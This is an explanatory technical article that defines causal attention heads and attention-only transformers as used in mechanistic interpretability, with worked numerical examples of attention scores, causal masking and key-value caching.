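# Causal Attention Heads and Attention-Only Transformers: The Formal Definition Used in Mechanistic Interpretability

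## Background: how a language model turns text into vectors

A causal attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. At each position in a text, the head compares that position with itself and all earlier positions, converts the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from those positions. The head is called "causal" because information moves only from earlier text to later text. An attention-only transformer is a language model that has only layers of these heads between its input and output stages. An ordinary transformer also contains multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which apply a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

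The definitions of a causal attention head and an attention-only transformer matter most in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field write the definitions in their own form. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out that form as part of a study of very small language models at the AI company Anthropic. Understanding it takes a little linear algebra and some knowledge of a language model's inputs and outputs.

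### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022), which gives pseudocode for the main transformer types, uses the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." to compare ways of splitting text into tokens. Splitting it into characters gives 36 tokens, and long texts become very long sequences. Splitting it into words gives only seven, but a vocabulary of whole words has to be very large and still has no entry for a new word. Current vocabularies instead contain common word segments such as "ing" and "pre", many frequent words, and every single character, so that some combination of tokens can spell any word.

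Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, typically attach a space to the word after it, so the same word can be split differently with and without a leading space. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is one token with its leading space, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Their tokenizer's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries.

Predicting one token at a time is enough to assign a probability to a whole text, because the probability of a sequence factors into a chain:

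P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × P(w₃ given w₁ and w₂)

If a model gives the three tokens in a sequence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in turn, the sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers in its matrices, to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the training text. A decoder-only transformer, the type discussed here, makes a prediction at every position in one pass, and the probabilities at position i are for the token at position i + 1.

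### From a token to a vector

A neural network computes with numbers, so each token needs a numerical form. The simplest is a one-hot vector: a column of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own index and 0 everywhere else. Write t_i for the one-hot vector of the token at position i. These vectors are very long, and they treat every pair of different tokens as equally unlike. The model therefore multiplies each one by an embedding matrix, W_E, which has one column per vocabulary token and d_model rows. The result is a much shorter vector, the token's embedding:

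x_i = W_E t_i

Multiplying a matrix by a vector scales each column of the matrix by the matching entry of the vector and adds up the results. In a toy example with a vocabulary of three tokens and a d_model of 2, the columns of W_E might be (2, 1), (0, 3) and (−1, 0). Multiplying W_E by the vector (1, 0, 2) gives 1 × (2, 1) + 0 × (0, 3) + 2 × (−1, 0), which is (0, 1). Multiplying it by the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) gives the second column, (0, 3), so multiplying by a one-hot vector is equivalent to looking up a column in a table. In the models that Elhage and colleagues used most, d_model is 768, so W_E holds about 38 million numbers, all learned in training.

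Writing the lookup as a multiplication is useful because matrix multiplication is linear. Multiplying the sum of two vectors by W gives the same result as multiplying each by W and then adding. Applying B and then A to a vector is also the same as applying the single matrix AB. Interpretability researchers use these two facts in nearly all the algebraic rewriting they do on attention heads.

The lookup ignores context, so the token " bank" gets the same column of W_E in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, whether it is at position 3 or position 300. Many models add a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position. Attention heads bring in information from the surrounding words.

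### Dot products, logits and the softmax

The dot product of two vectors with the same number of entries is the sum of their entries multiplied pair by pair. For (1, 2) and (2, 4), it is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The dot product serves as a measure of how well two vectors match. It is positive when they point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (2, −1) is 0, and that of (1, 2) and (−1, −2) is −5. The dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors. The vector (10, 0) points well away from (1, 2), but their dot product is also 10 because (10, 0) is long. A high dot product can therefore come from alignment, length or both. This matters wherever a model uses dot products to compare vectors, as an attention head does when it compares a vector called a query with others called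 keys.

When a matrix multiplies a vector, each entry of the result is the dot product of one row of the matrix with that vector. After its last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at each position by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score, called its logit, is therefore the dot product of that token's row with the final vector, and it measures how well the two match.

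Logits can be any size and can be negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

softmax(s)_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only differences between logits matter, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities. Each extra point of difference multiplies the ratio between two probabilities by e. Multiplying all three logits by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, pushes the first probability above 0.9999. Softmax then behaves almost like a rule that picks the maximum, although finite logits never give a probability of exactly zero.

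A transformer uses this function in two places. At the output, it runs over the vocabulary and produces next-token probabilities. Inside each attention head, it runs over positions in the text and produces the weights the head uses to add up information from those positions.

### The smallest model, and the idea of rank

Joining the first step directly to the last gives a complete, if poor, language model. Elhage and colleagues call it a zero-layer transformer. It turns a token into a vector and the vector straight into logits:

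logits at position i = W_U W_E t_i

A zero-layer transformer doesn't move information between positions, so it can use only the present token to predict the next. It can at best approximate bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another in the training text. The product W_U W_E is a table with one column for each present token and one row for each possible next token. Every larger transformer in this family has the same product as one term of its output. According to Elhage and colleagues, in larger models this term often seems to represent pairings that general grammatical rules don't describe, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

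Phuong and Hutter note that some models use the transpose of the embedding matrix as W_U instead of learning W_U separately. This would be awkward in a zero-layer model, because the logit for "Obama" after "Barack" would have to equal the logit for "Barack" after "Obama". Elhage and colleagues keep the two matrices distinct and warn against reading "unembedding" as the inverse of embedding.

With a vocabulary of 50,000, the matrix W_U W_E has 2.5 billion entries, but they cannot vary independently because the matrix has limited rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. For example, a matrix with columns (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank one because every output is a multiple of (1, 2). A product of matrices never has higher rank than any of its factors. Because W_U W_E passes through vectors of length 768, its rank is at most 768, and the roughly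 77 million numbers in the two factors determine all 2.5 billion entries. The matrices that describe an attention head are also products of this kind, with a smaller inner dimension, often only 64.

### Mechanistic interpretability and circuits

We can inspect all of these matrices, but knowing every number in a model doesn't tell us what the model does with them. Elhage and colleagues compare working this out to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. According to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, much of the earlier interpretability research tried to explain why a model had made one particular decision, for instance which parts of an image had tipped a classifier, while mechanistic researchers try to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. A more recent review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural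 Networks* (2026), likewise describes the aim as finding the algorithm a model implements internally, not just the inputs or neurons that correlate with its behaviour.

A network can learn a method far from what a person would guess. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, rather than adding and carrying as a person might. Cases like this are the argument for reverse engineering, which they divide into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses.

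A mechanism found in this way is usually called a circuit. This sense of the term comes from work on vision models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations, often a single neuron. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves in a given orientation. The weights feeding those neurons came mostly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before, arranged along the shape of the curve.

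Work on language models uses the word "circuit" more loosely. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes circuits as pathways of attention heads and MLP neurons responsible for a well-defined behaviour, so the parts are components of the architecture rather than features. Elhage and colleagues also apply the term to products of weight matrices that run through a single head. This looser usage assumes that a head is a sensible unit to study. Sharkey and colleagues doubt this, citing evidence that individual heads, like individual neurons, can serve several unrelated functions. The formal definition of a head still specifies exactly what the head computes, but that computation may not have a single meaning.

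### Where the definition comes from

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer as a translation system in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It has two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence, and each of its positions can use information from every other. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Each of its positions can use the encoder's output and the translation so far, but a mask blocks later positions. Causal attention heads derive from this masked attention in the decoder.

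Despite its title, "Attention Is All You Need" describes a model that is not attention-only in the sense used here, because every layer also contains a feed-forward network, or MLP. Vaswani and colleagues did without recurrence, in which a network works through a text step by step, and convolution, in which it slides a fixed window of weights along the text.

Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) then removed the encoder in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*. Their task was to generate the opening of a Wikipedia article from a large amount of reference text. They joined the source text and the target article into one sequence, with a separator token between them, and trained a decoder alone to predict each next token. Dropping the encoder removed almost half the parameters and allowed the model to learn from longer inputs. The encoder-decoder version failed to learn from inputs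 of 2,000 tokens, whereas the decoder kept improving up to 4,000, where the hardware ran out of memory.

In the same year, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a decoder-only transformer on over 7,000 unpublished books and then adapted it to tasks such as question answering (*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). This model, OpenAI's first GPT, had 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of length 768. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also decoder-only. The heads in encoder-only transformers, of which BERT is the best known, are not causal because they use text from both directions.

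Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers from the decoder-only model for two reasons. Attention heads raised problems that had not come up in earlier work on vision circuits, and isolating them allowed a cleaner treatment. The researchers had also had much less success understanding MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of their work. Their example models have at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, but most are as wide as the first GPT, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions in each layer.

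Elhage and colleagues rewrote the remaining attention for a separate reason. The same computation can be written in many equivalent ways, and machine-learning papers tend to choose the one that runs fastest. The researchers expected that "the most human-interpretable representation" of a model would probably not be the most efficient to compute. They did not present the underlying algebra as new, and they credited earlier papers with much of it. The zero-layer model illustrates the difference between the two kinds of representation. A program should keep W_E and W_U separate, because looking up a column of 768 numbers and multiplying it by W_U takes far less memory than storing their product, a table of 2.5 billion entries. But the table is more useful for finding out what the model has learned about "Barack", because a single entry gives the score for "Obama".

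## One attention head, step by step

An attention head is a function that takes n vectors, x_1 to x_n, and returns n vectors of the same length. Each x_i has d_model entries and belongs to position i in the text. In the first layer, x_i is the embedding of the token at that position. In later layers, it also contains whatever the earlier layers have added. The head's output at position i, written h(x)_i, depends on x_i and the vectors before it but not on later ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token and could otherwise read it directly.

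Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example of what such a function is for. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road. The embedding of "it" is the same in both sentences. A causal model can't use the later words when it processes "it", so a useful output at that position would draw on both "chicken" and "road". A head can produce such an output by giving those two positions large weights.

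### Queries, keys and values

The simplest way to set the weights would be to take the dot product of the vectors themselves, x_i · x_j. Jurafsky and Martin start with this version before giving the real one. One problem is that each position would tend to give itself the most weight, because a vector usually has a high dot product with itself. Another is that the comparison is symmetric, so "it" would match "chicken" as strongly as "chicken" matches "it".

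A real head first multiplies each vector by three learned matrices:

q_i = W_Q x_i  k_i = W_K x_i  v_i = W_V x_i

The head uses the query q_i when position i is a destination, where the head gathers information. It uses the key k_i when position i is a source, comparing k_i with the queries of other positions and of position i itself. The value v_i is what position i contributes when a destination gives it weight. Every position has all three vectors because every position is both a destination and a source.

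*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares the query to a request, the keys to addresses and the values to the contents stored there. The analogy helps if we remember that a head returns a blend of the contents of all the addresses, rather than the contents of just one as an ordinary memory does.

W_Q, W_K and W_V each have d_head rows and d_model columns, so queries, keys and values are vectors of length d_head. Queries and keys must have equal lengths because the head takes their dot product. Values could have a different length, and Jurafsky and Martin use a separate symbol for it, but in the original transformer all three vectors have 64 entries.

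### Scores, weights and the weighted sum

The head scores each pair of a destination i and a source j by taking the dot product of the query and the key and dividing by the square root of d_head:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

It then discards every score for which j is greater than i and applies the softmax to the rest of each row:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(s_im)

The result is the attention pattern A, a table with one row per destination and one column per source. All entries to the right of the diagonal are zero. The entries in row i that remain are positive and sum to one, and the head uses them to average the values:

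r_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} A_ij v_j

Elhage and colleagues call r_i the result vector. It still has only d_head entries, so a fourth learned matrix, W_O, converts it back to the length of the input:

h(x)_i = W_O r_i

The model then adds h(x)_i and the outputs of the layer's other heads to x_i. The table gives each object's shape in general, at the size Elhage and colleagues used most, and in the small example that follows.

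| Object | Shape | d_model = 768, d_head = 64 | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x_i | d_model | 768 | 2 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | 1 × 2 |
| Query q_i, key k_i, value v_i | d_head | 64 | 1 |
| Score s_ij | one number | one number | one number |
| Attention pattern A | n × n | n × n | 3 × 3 |
| Result r_i | d_head | 64 | 1 |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | 2 × 1 |
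| Output h(x)_i | d_model | 768 | 2 |

At the larger size, the four matrices have 49,152 entries each, or 196,608 in total. This number doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the head applies the same matrices at every position. The attention pattern A does grow with the text. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained accept up to 2,048 tokens, and at that length A has about 4.2 million entries. The head computes these entries anew for each text using the trained matrices, so they aren't parameters.

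### A worked example with three tokens

Take a text of three tokens, with d_model = 2 and d_head = 1. The inputs are

x_1 = (1, 0)  x_2 = (0, 1)  x_3 = (1, 1)

and the head's matrices are

W_Q = ln 2 · [1, 0]  W_K = [1, 2]  W_V = [1, −1]  W_O = (2, 1)ᵀ

The superscript T means that W_O is a column. The factor ln 2, about 0.693, is used only to make the exponentials whole numbers, since exp(ln 2) = 2. With d_head = 1, the divisor √d_head is 1 and has no effect.

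W_Q maps each input to ln 2 times its first entry, so the queries are ln 2, 0 and ln 2. W_K adds the first entry to twice the second, giving keys of 1, 2 and 3. W_V subtracts the second entry from the first, giving values of 1, −1 and 0.

At position 3, the query is ln 2 and all three sources are available. The scores are the query times each key:

s_31 = ln 2  s_32 = 2 ln 2  s_33 = 3 ln 2

Their exponentials are 2, 4 and 8, which sum to 14. Dividing by 14 gives weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The result is the average of the values with these weights:

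r_3 = 1/7 × 1 + 2/7 × (−1) + 4/7 × 0 = −1/7

Multiplying by W_O gives the output, −1/7 × (2, 1) = (−2/7, −1/7).

At position 2, the query is 0, so both scores are 0 and positions 1 and 2 each get weight 1/2. Their values, 1 and −1, cancel, so the output is (0, 0). Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever the score. Its result is 1, and its output is (2, 1).

| Destination | Weight on source 1 | Weight on source 2 | Weight on source 3 | Result r_i | Output h(x)_i |
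|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | −1/7 | (−2/7, −1/7) |

At position 3, source 2 contributes −2/7 and source 1 contributes 1/7, which cancels half of source 2's contribution. Source 3 has the largest weight but contributes nothing because its value is 0. The result is −1/7, which does not equal the value of any source.

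Every output in the table is a multiple of (2, 1), the only column of W_O. The outputs of a head with d_head = 64 span at most 64 of the 768 dimensions. Swapping x_1 and x_2 would leave the output at position 3 unchanged, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A head can distinguish "The dog bit the man." from "The man bit the dog." at the full stop only if the vectors or the scores depend on position.

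### Which steps are linear

A head is not linear, since doubling all its inputs does not generally double its outputs. In the example, doubling the three inputs doubles every query, key and value. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the scores quadruple, and those at position 3 become 4 ln 2, 8 ln 2 and 12 ln 2. The weights change from 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to 1/273, 16/273 and 256/273. The output changes from about (−0.29, −0.14) to about (−0.22, −0.11), which is closer to zero because nearly all the weight is now on source 3, whose value is zero.

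Computing the queries, keys and values is linear, and so is the final multiplication by W_O. A score is linear in either the destination's vector or the source's vector when the other is fixed, but not in both together. The softmax is not linear. The weighted sum is linear in the values when the weights are fixed.

All the nonlinearity is therefore in how the head computes A. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model once, record its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns fixed. Each head is then a linear function of its inputs. With the original weights fixed at 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, doubling the inputs in the example gives (−4/7, −2/7). Because the head computes A separately from applying it, researchers can also merge W_Q with W_K, and W_O with W_V, and study a head as two matrices.

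### Why heads divide the scores by √d_head

The divisor corrects for the fact that dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger. Vaswani and colleagues explain this with a simple model, in which the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is a sum of d_head terms:

q · k = q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2 + … + q_d k_d

(Here the subscripts number the entries of one vector, and d is short for d_head.) Each term has mean 0 and variance 1, because the variance of a product of two independent variables with mean 0 is the product of their variances. Variances of independent terms add, so the dot product has variance d_head and standard deviation √d_head. Dividing by √d_head brings the standard deviation back to 1, whatever the head's size.

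With d_head = 64, the standard deviation before scaling is 8. Suppose one source's dot product is one standard deviation above the mean and another's is one below. They differ by 16, so without scaling the softmax would give the first source about 8.9 million times the weight of the second. After scaling they differ by 2, and the ratio is about 7.4.

The independence assumption suits a head with random initial weights but not a trained one, because training makes particular queries match particular keys. Zhao therefore describes the near one-hot softmax as a problem of early training. The divisor changes where training starts but not which functions a head can compute, since a head without it could reach the same scores with a smaller W_Q.

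Extreme weights are a problem because training relies on gradients. A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes, and a parameter with a gradient near zero hardly moves. For the softmax, *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) gives the rates at which a weight responds to its own score and to another score in the same row:

∂A_ij / ∂s_ij = A_ij (1 − A_ij)  ∂A_ij / ∂s_ik = −A_ij A_ik for k ≠ j

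In the example, the weight on source 3 is 4/7, and its derivative with respect to source 3's score is 12/49, or about 0.24. If the weight were 0.999, the derivative would be about 0.001.

Combining these rates with the values shows how a score affects the result:

∂r_i / ∂s_ik = A_ik (v_k − r_i)

At position 3, the rates for the three scores are 8/49, −12/49 and 4/49. Raising source 3's score raises the result even though that source's value is zero, because zero is above the current average of −1/7. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives the corresponding formula for the model's error. Gradient descent raises the scores of sources whose values would reduce the error more than the current average does, and lowers the scores of the others.

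The formula also explains why every score in a row has a tiny gradient when the softmax saturates, meaning that one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. A_ik is near zero for the sources with almost no weight, and the difference between v_k and r_i is near zero for the source with almost all the weight. *Echo* (2026) proves that the gradient with respect to the query is exactly zero when one weight is exactly 1, which is always the case at position 1.

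*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) reports that when a head saturates, W_Q and W_K receive very little gradient, because they affect the output only through the scores. W_V and W_O can still learn, because the gradient reaches them through the weighted sum. A head that saturates too early can therefore keep adjusting what information it moves, but it is slow to change which positions it reads from. Saturation in a trained head isn't necessarily a fault, since some useful heads give nearly all their weight to one position.

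Vaswani and colleagues wrote only that they suspected small softmax gradients were the reason the divisor was needed. They cited earlier experiments that compared unscaled dot-product attention with additive attention, which scores each pair with a small neural network. The two did about equally well when the vectors were short, but dot-product attention did worse when the vectors were long.

### Weights that sum to one

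As with logits, only the differences between scores in a row matter, because adding a constant to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. In the example, subtracting ln 2 from each score at position 3 leaves 0, ln 2 and 2 ln 2. The exponentials are then 1, 2 and 4, and the weights are still 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Adding the same vector to every key also leaves the weights unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row.

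A score alone therefore does not determine a source's weight. A score of 2 ln 2 gives source 2 a weight of 2/7 at position 3, but the weight would be close to 1 if the other scores were far lower. This makes scores difficult to compare across destinations, and Elhage and colleagues report that they found no clearly right way to normalise them.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes a head's result as a convex combination of values, because the weights are positive and sum to one. If the values are one-dimensional, the result lies between the smallest and the largest value available. A head also cannot attend to nothing, because its weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged.

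A head can still have an output of zero. At position 2 in the example, the values 1 and −1 cancel, but this requires equal weights and opposite values. A head can do this more dependably by putting nearly all the weight on a source with a value close to zero, as happened at position 3 when the inputs doubled. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that if all the weight is on one source, the output is exactly zero only if that source's value, after multiplication by W_O, is zero. Trained models often use the first token for this purpose, and researchers then call it an attention sink.

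Some variants of attention drop the constraint. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator. At position 3 in the example, the denominator becomes 15 and the weights become 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15, which sum to 14/15. The extra 1 works like an additional source with a score of 0 and a value of zero. Lowering all the scores together now reduces the total weight, so the head can come arbitrarily close to attending to nothing. Sigmoid attention goes further and converts each score to a weight separately, so one source's weight doesn't depend on the other sources' scores.

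## The causal mask: why each position sees only itself and earlier tokens

At position i, a language model has to predict the token at position i + 1. During training, that token is already in the input. In "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", the model should learn to predict "pie" when it reaches "apple". If a head could read the next position, it could just copy "pie" from there. Training would reinforce this copying because it brings the prediction error close to zero, but the model would be useless for generating text, where the next token doesn't exist yet. The causal mask prevents this by removing every source position later than the destination position. Zhao describes the mask as a structural constraint rather than a learned preference. Heads would be unlikely to learn to ignore later tokens, since reading them reduces the training error.

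Position i itself stays available as a source. This doesn't reveal the next token, because the token at i is part of the text that the model is continuing. Excluding it would leave position 1 with no sources, and the softmax there would divide zero by zero. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) rules out such cases in its definition of a mask, which allows any pattern of permitted and forbidden sources as long as every destination has at least one permitted source.

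The "causal" in "causal mask" refers to the order of the text, not to causal inference, which estimates causes and effects from data. A large attention weight on a source doesn't show that the source caused the prediction. Interpretability researchers also make causal claims in the ordinary sense, for instance when they change a vector inside a model and measure the effect on the output.

### Equivalent forms of the mask

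The definition of a head in the previous section applies the mask by restricting the softmax and the weighted sum to sources j ≤ i. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) uses the same form, with both sums running from 1 to the current position. Programs usually compute all n × n scores at once, so they need a way to discard those with j > i.

One way to apply the causal mask is to add a matrix M to the attention scores before the softmax, where M_ij is 0 if j ≤ i and −∞ otherwise. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later positions contribute nothing to the softmax's numerator or denominator. Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) write the mask this way in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*. Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode overwrites the scores of later positions with −∞, which has the same effect. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*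 (2026) reproduces a line of code that does the same from nanoGPT, a small open-source GPT implementation.

The other rule multiplies the exponentials by a matrix Λ of ones and zeros, and normalises afterwards:

A_ij = Λ_ij exp(s_ij) / Σ_m Λ_im exp(s_im)

Huben and Morris use this form. For three tokens, the two matrices are:

| Destination | Row of M (added to scores) | Row of Λ (multiplied into exponentials) |
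|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −∞, −∞ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, −∞ | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Adding 0 to a score multiplies its exponential by 1, and adding −∞ multiplies it by 0, so all three forms give the same attention pattern.

A large finite number can replace infinity if a small error is acceptable. Huben and Morris show that if no score in a row of N entries exceeds b in absolute value, adding an Ω greater than ln(N/ε) + 2b to every permitted score keeps the total weight on forbidden sources below ε. For a row of 2,048 entries with scores between −10 and 10, an Ω of 35 keeps that total below 0.001. In their construction, the head's own weights produce the extra Ω by acting on vectors that include a one-hot label for the position. A head can thus approximate any mask without an external rule, although Huben and Morris warn that such a head would train poorly.

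### Mistakes that let later tokens through

The three-token example from the previous section shows what goes wrong without a mask. Positions 1 and 3 have the same query, ln 2, so without a mask they would have the same weights (1/7, 2/7 and 4/7) and the same result, −1/7. Now change x_3 from (1, 1) to (2, 0). The key at position 3 falls from 3 to 2, and the value rises from 0 to 2. The exponentials at position 1 become 2, 4 and 4, the weights become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the result is

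0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.6

Without the mask, changing the third token moves the result at the first position from −1/7 to 0.6. The mask keeps that result at 1 whatever the third token is.

Filling the forbidden scores with 0 instead of −∞ doesn't work, because exp(0) is 1. Row 1 then has scores of ln 2, 0 and 0, exponentials of 2, 1 and 1, and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The later tokens can no longer change these weights, but their values still enter the sum.

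A subtler mistake is to apply the softmax to the full row and then set the forbidden weights to zero. This keeps later values out of the output, but later keys still affect the softmax denominator. Replacing the original x_3 with the new one therefore changes the weight on source 1 from 1/7 to 1/5. Rescaling the row to sum to one would fix this.

| Treatment of later sources | Result at position 1, x_3 = (1, 1) | Result at position 1, x_3 = (2, 0) |
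|---|---|---|
| No mask | −1/7 | 3/5 |
| Scores filled with 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Weights set to 0 after the softmax | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| Correct mask | 1 | 1 |

Published formulas can also contain this kind of error. The matrix formula in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) multiplies the scores by a mask whose forbidden entries are −∞. This works only for positive scores, because a negative score times −∞ is +∞, which would send the weight to the forbidden source. The paper's step-by-step formula is correct.

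### Why the whole model is causal

The mask applies within a single head, but its restriction also holds across a model with many heads in many layers. Induction over the layers proves that position 2 cannot receive information about token 5, even indirectly from a source that has already read it.

After every layer ℓ, the vector at position i, written x_i^(ℓ), depends only on tokens 1 to i.

- **Before the first layer:** x_i^(0) is the embedding of token i, plus a vector for the position itself in models that use one. It depends on no other token.
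- **From one layer to the next:** Suppose the claim holds after layer ℓ. A head in the next layer computes its query at i from x_i^(ℓ), and its keys and values from x_j^(ℓ) with j ≤ i. By assumption, each of these vectors depends only on tokens up to j, and so only on tokens up to i. The scores, weights and weighted sum at i use nothing else. The layer adds the heads' outputs to x_i^(ℓ), so x_i^(ℓ+1) also depends only on tokens 1 to i.

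The unembedding acts on each position separately, so the logits at position i also depend only on the tokens up to and including position i. The proof also covers ordinary decoder-only transformers, because MLP layers act on each position separately too.

The argument doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it holds for both trained and untrained models. It does require the mask in every head, since a single unmasked head would let later tokens affect earlier positions. A simple way to test a program is to change the last token of a text and check that the logits at all earlier positions stay the same. The earlier tokens themselves must not change in this test. Adding letters to the end of a text can change them, because the tokenizer may split the last word differently.

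The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions, but later positions can still attend to earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position i both to predict token i + 1 and to supply useful keys and values to later positions. As a result, the vector at position i may contain information that doesn't help predict token i + 1.

### Many predictions from one pass

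The logits at position i depend only on tokens 1 to i, so they are the same as if the text had ended there. One pass over n tokens therefore gives n valid next-token predictions, one for each prefix. In training, the correct answer for each of the first n − 1 predictions is the next token in the text.

Without the mask, a program would have to run the model separately on every prefix to get predictions that don't use later tokens. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a masked head has about 2.1 million permitted scores in its pattern. Separate runs on all the prefixes would need about 1.4 billion, counting only permitted scores in each run. The ratio is (n + 2)/3 for a text of n tokens, so the mask saves proportionally more computation on longer texts.

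### Reusing keys and values in generation

A program generates text by appending one token at a time. By the proof above, each new token leaves the earlier vectors in every layer unchanged, so their keys and values stay the same too. The program can store these keys and values and reuse them, a method known as key-value caching. In Irie's step-by-step formula, the head computes a query, key and value for each new position, appends the key and value to the stored lists, and compares the new query with all the stored keys. The program doesn't need to store earlier queries, because the rows of the attention pattern that used them are already complete.

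In the three-token example, the cache holds keys of 1, 2 and 3 and values of 1, −1 and 0. Append a fourth token with x_4 = (2, 0). Its query is 2 ln 2, its key is 2 and its value is 2. The four exponentials are 4, 16, 64 and 16, which sum to 100, and the result is

r_4 = 0.04 × 1 + 0.16 × (−1) + 0.64 × 0 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.2

The head gets this without recomputing anything at positions 1 to 3. In an unmasked model, the fourth token would change the outputs at those positions, and therefore their keys and values in the second layer, so a cache would be out of date after every new token.

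*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) uses this procedure to define a head as a process that holds a state summarising the earlier tokens and updates it with each new key and value. The state has a separate accumulator for every possible query. For a softmax head, each accumulator needs only two running sums: the sum of the exponentials, and the sum of the values multiplied by their exponentials. Because future queries are unknown, in practice a program stores the keys and values themselves.

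In a layer with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, the key-value cache stores 1,536 numbers per position, or about 3.1 million for 2,048 positions. Tarasov and colleagues note that the cache can become the main memory bottleneck when a model works with long texts.

### Products of attention patterns

With zeros everywhere above the diagonal, a masked attention pattern is lower triangular. When a head in one layer reads what a head in an earlier layer wrote, the combined weights are the product of the two patterns:

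(A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾)_ij = Σ_m A⁽²⁾_im A⁽¹⁾_mj

A term is nonzero only if j ≤ m ≤ i, so the product is also lower triangular. Information can pass through intermediate positions on its way from j to i, but it never moves to an earlier position. The rows of the product also sum to one.

Multiplying the pattern from the three-token example by itself changes its third row from 7/49, 14/49 and 28/49 to 18/49, 15/49 and 16/49. The weight on position 1 rises from 0.14 to 0.37, and applying the pattern a third time raises it to 0.57. Position 1 can only read itself, while later positions can also read earlier ones, so weight traced back through the layers accumulates at position 1.

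Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version. As the number of layers grows, the combined weight on the first token approaches one at every position, regardless of the text. The proof relies on softmax giving every permitted source a positive weight. It also assumes bounded weight matrices and one head per layer, with each layer's output replacing its input. Actual transformers add the output to the input, so each position's vector also passes directly to the next layer. The theorem therefore identifies a tendency towards early tokens, but it doesn't predict that deep models will lose information about all the others.

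### How the mask affects token order

Without a mask or position encodings, rearranging the input tokens of an attention layer rearranges its outputs in the same way, and this holds for any number of stacked layers. Zuo and Guerzhoy point out that the prediction at the last position would then be the same for every ordering of the tokens before it.

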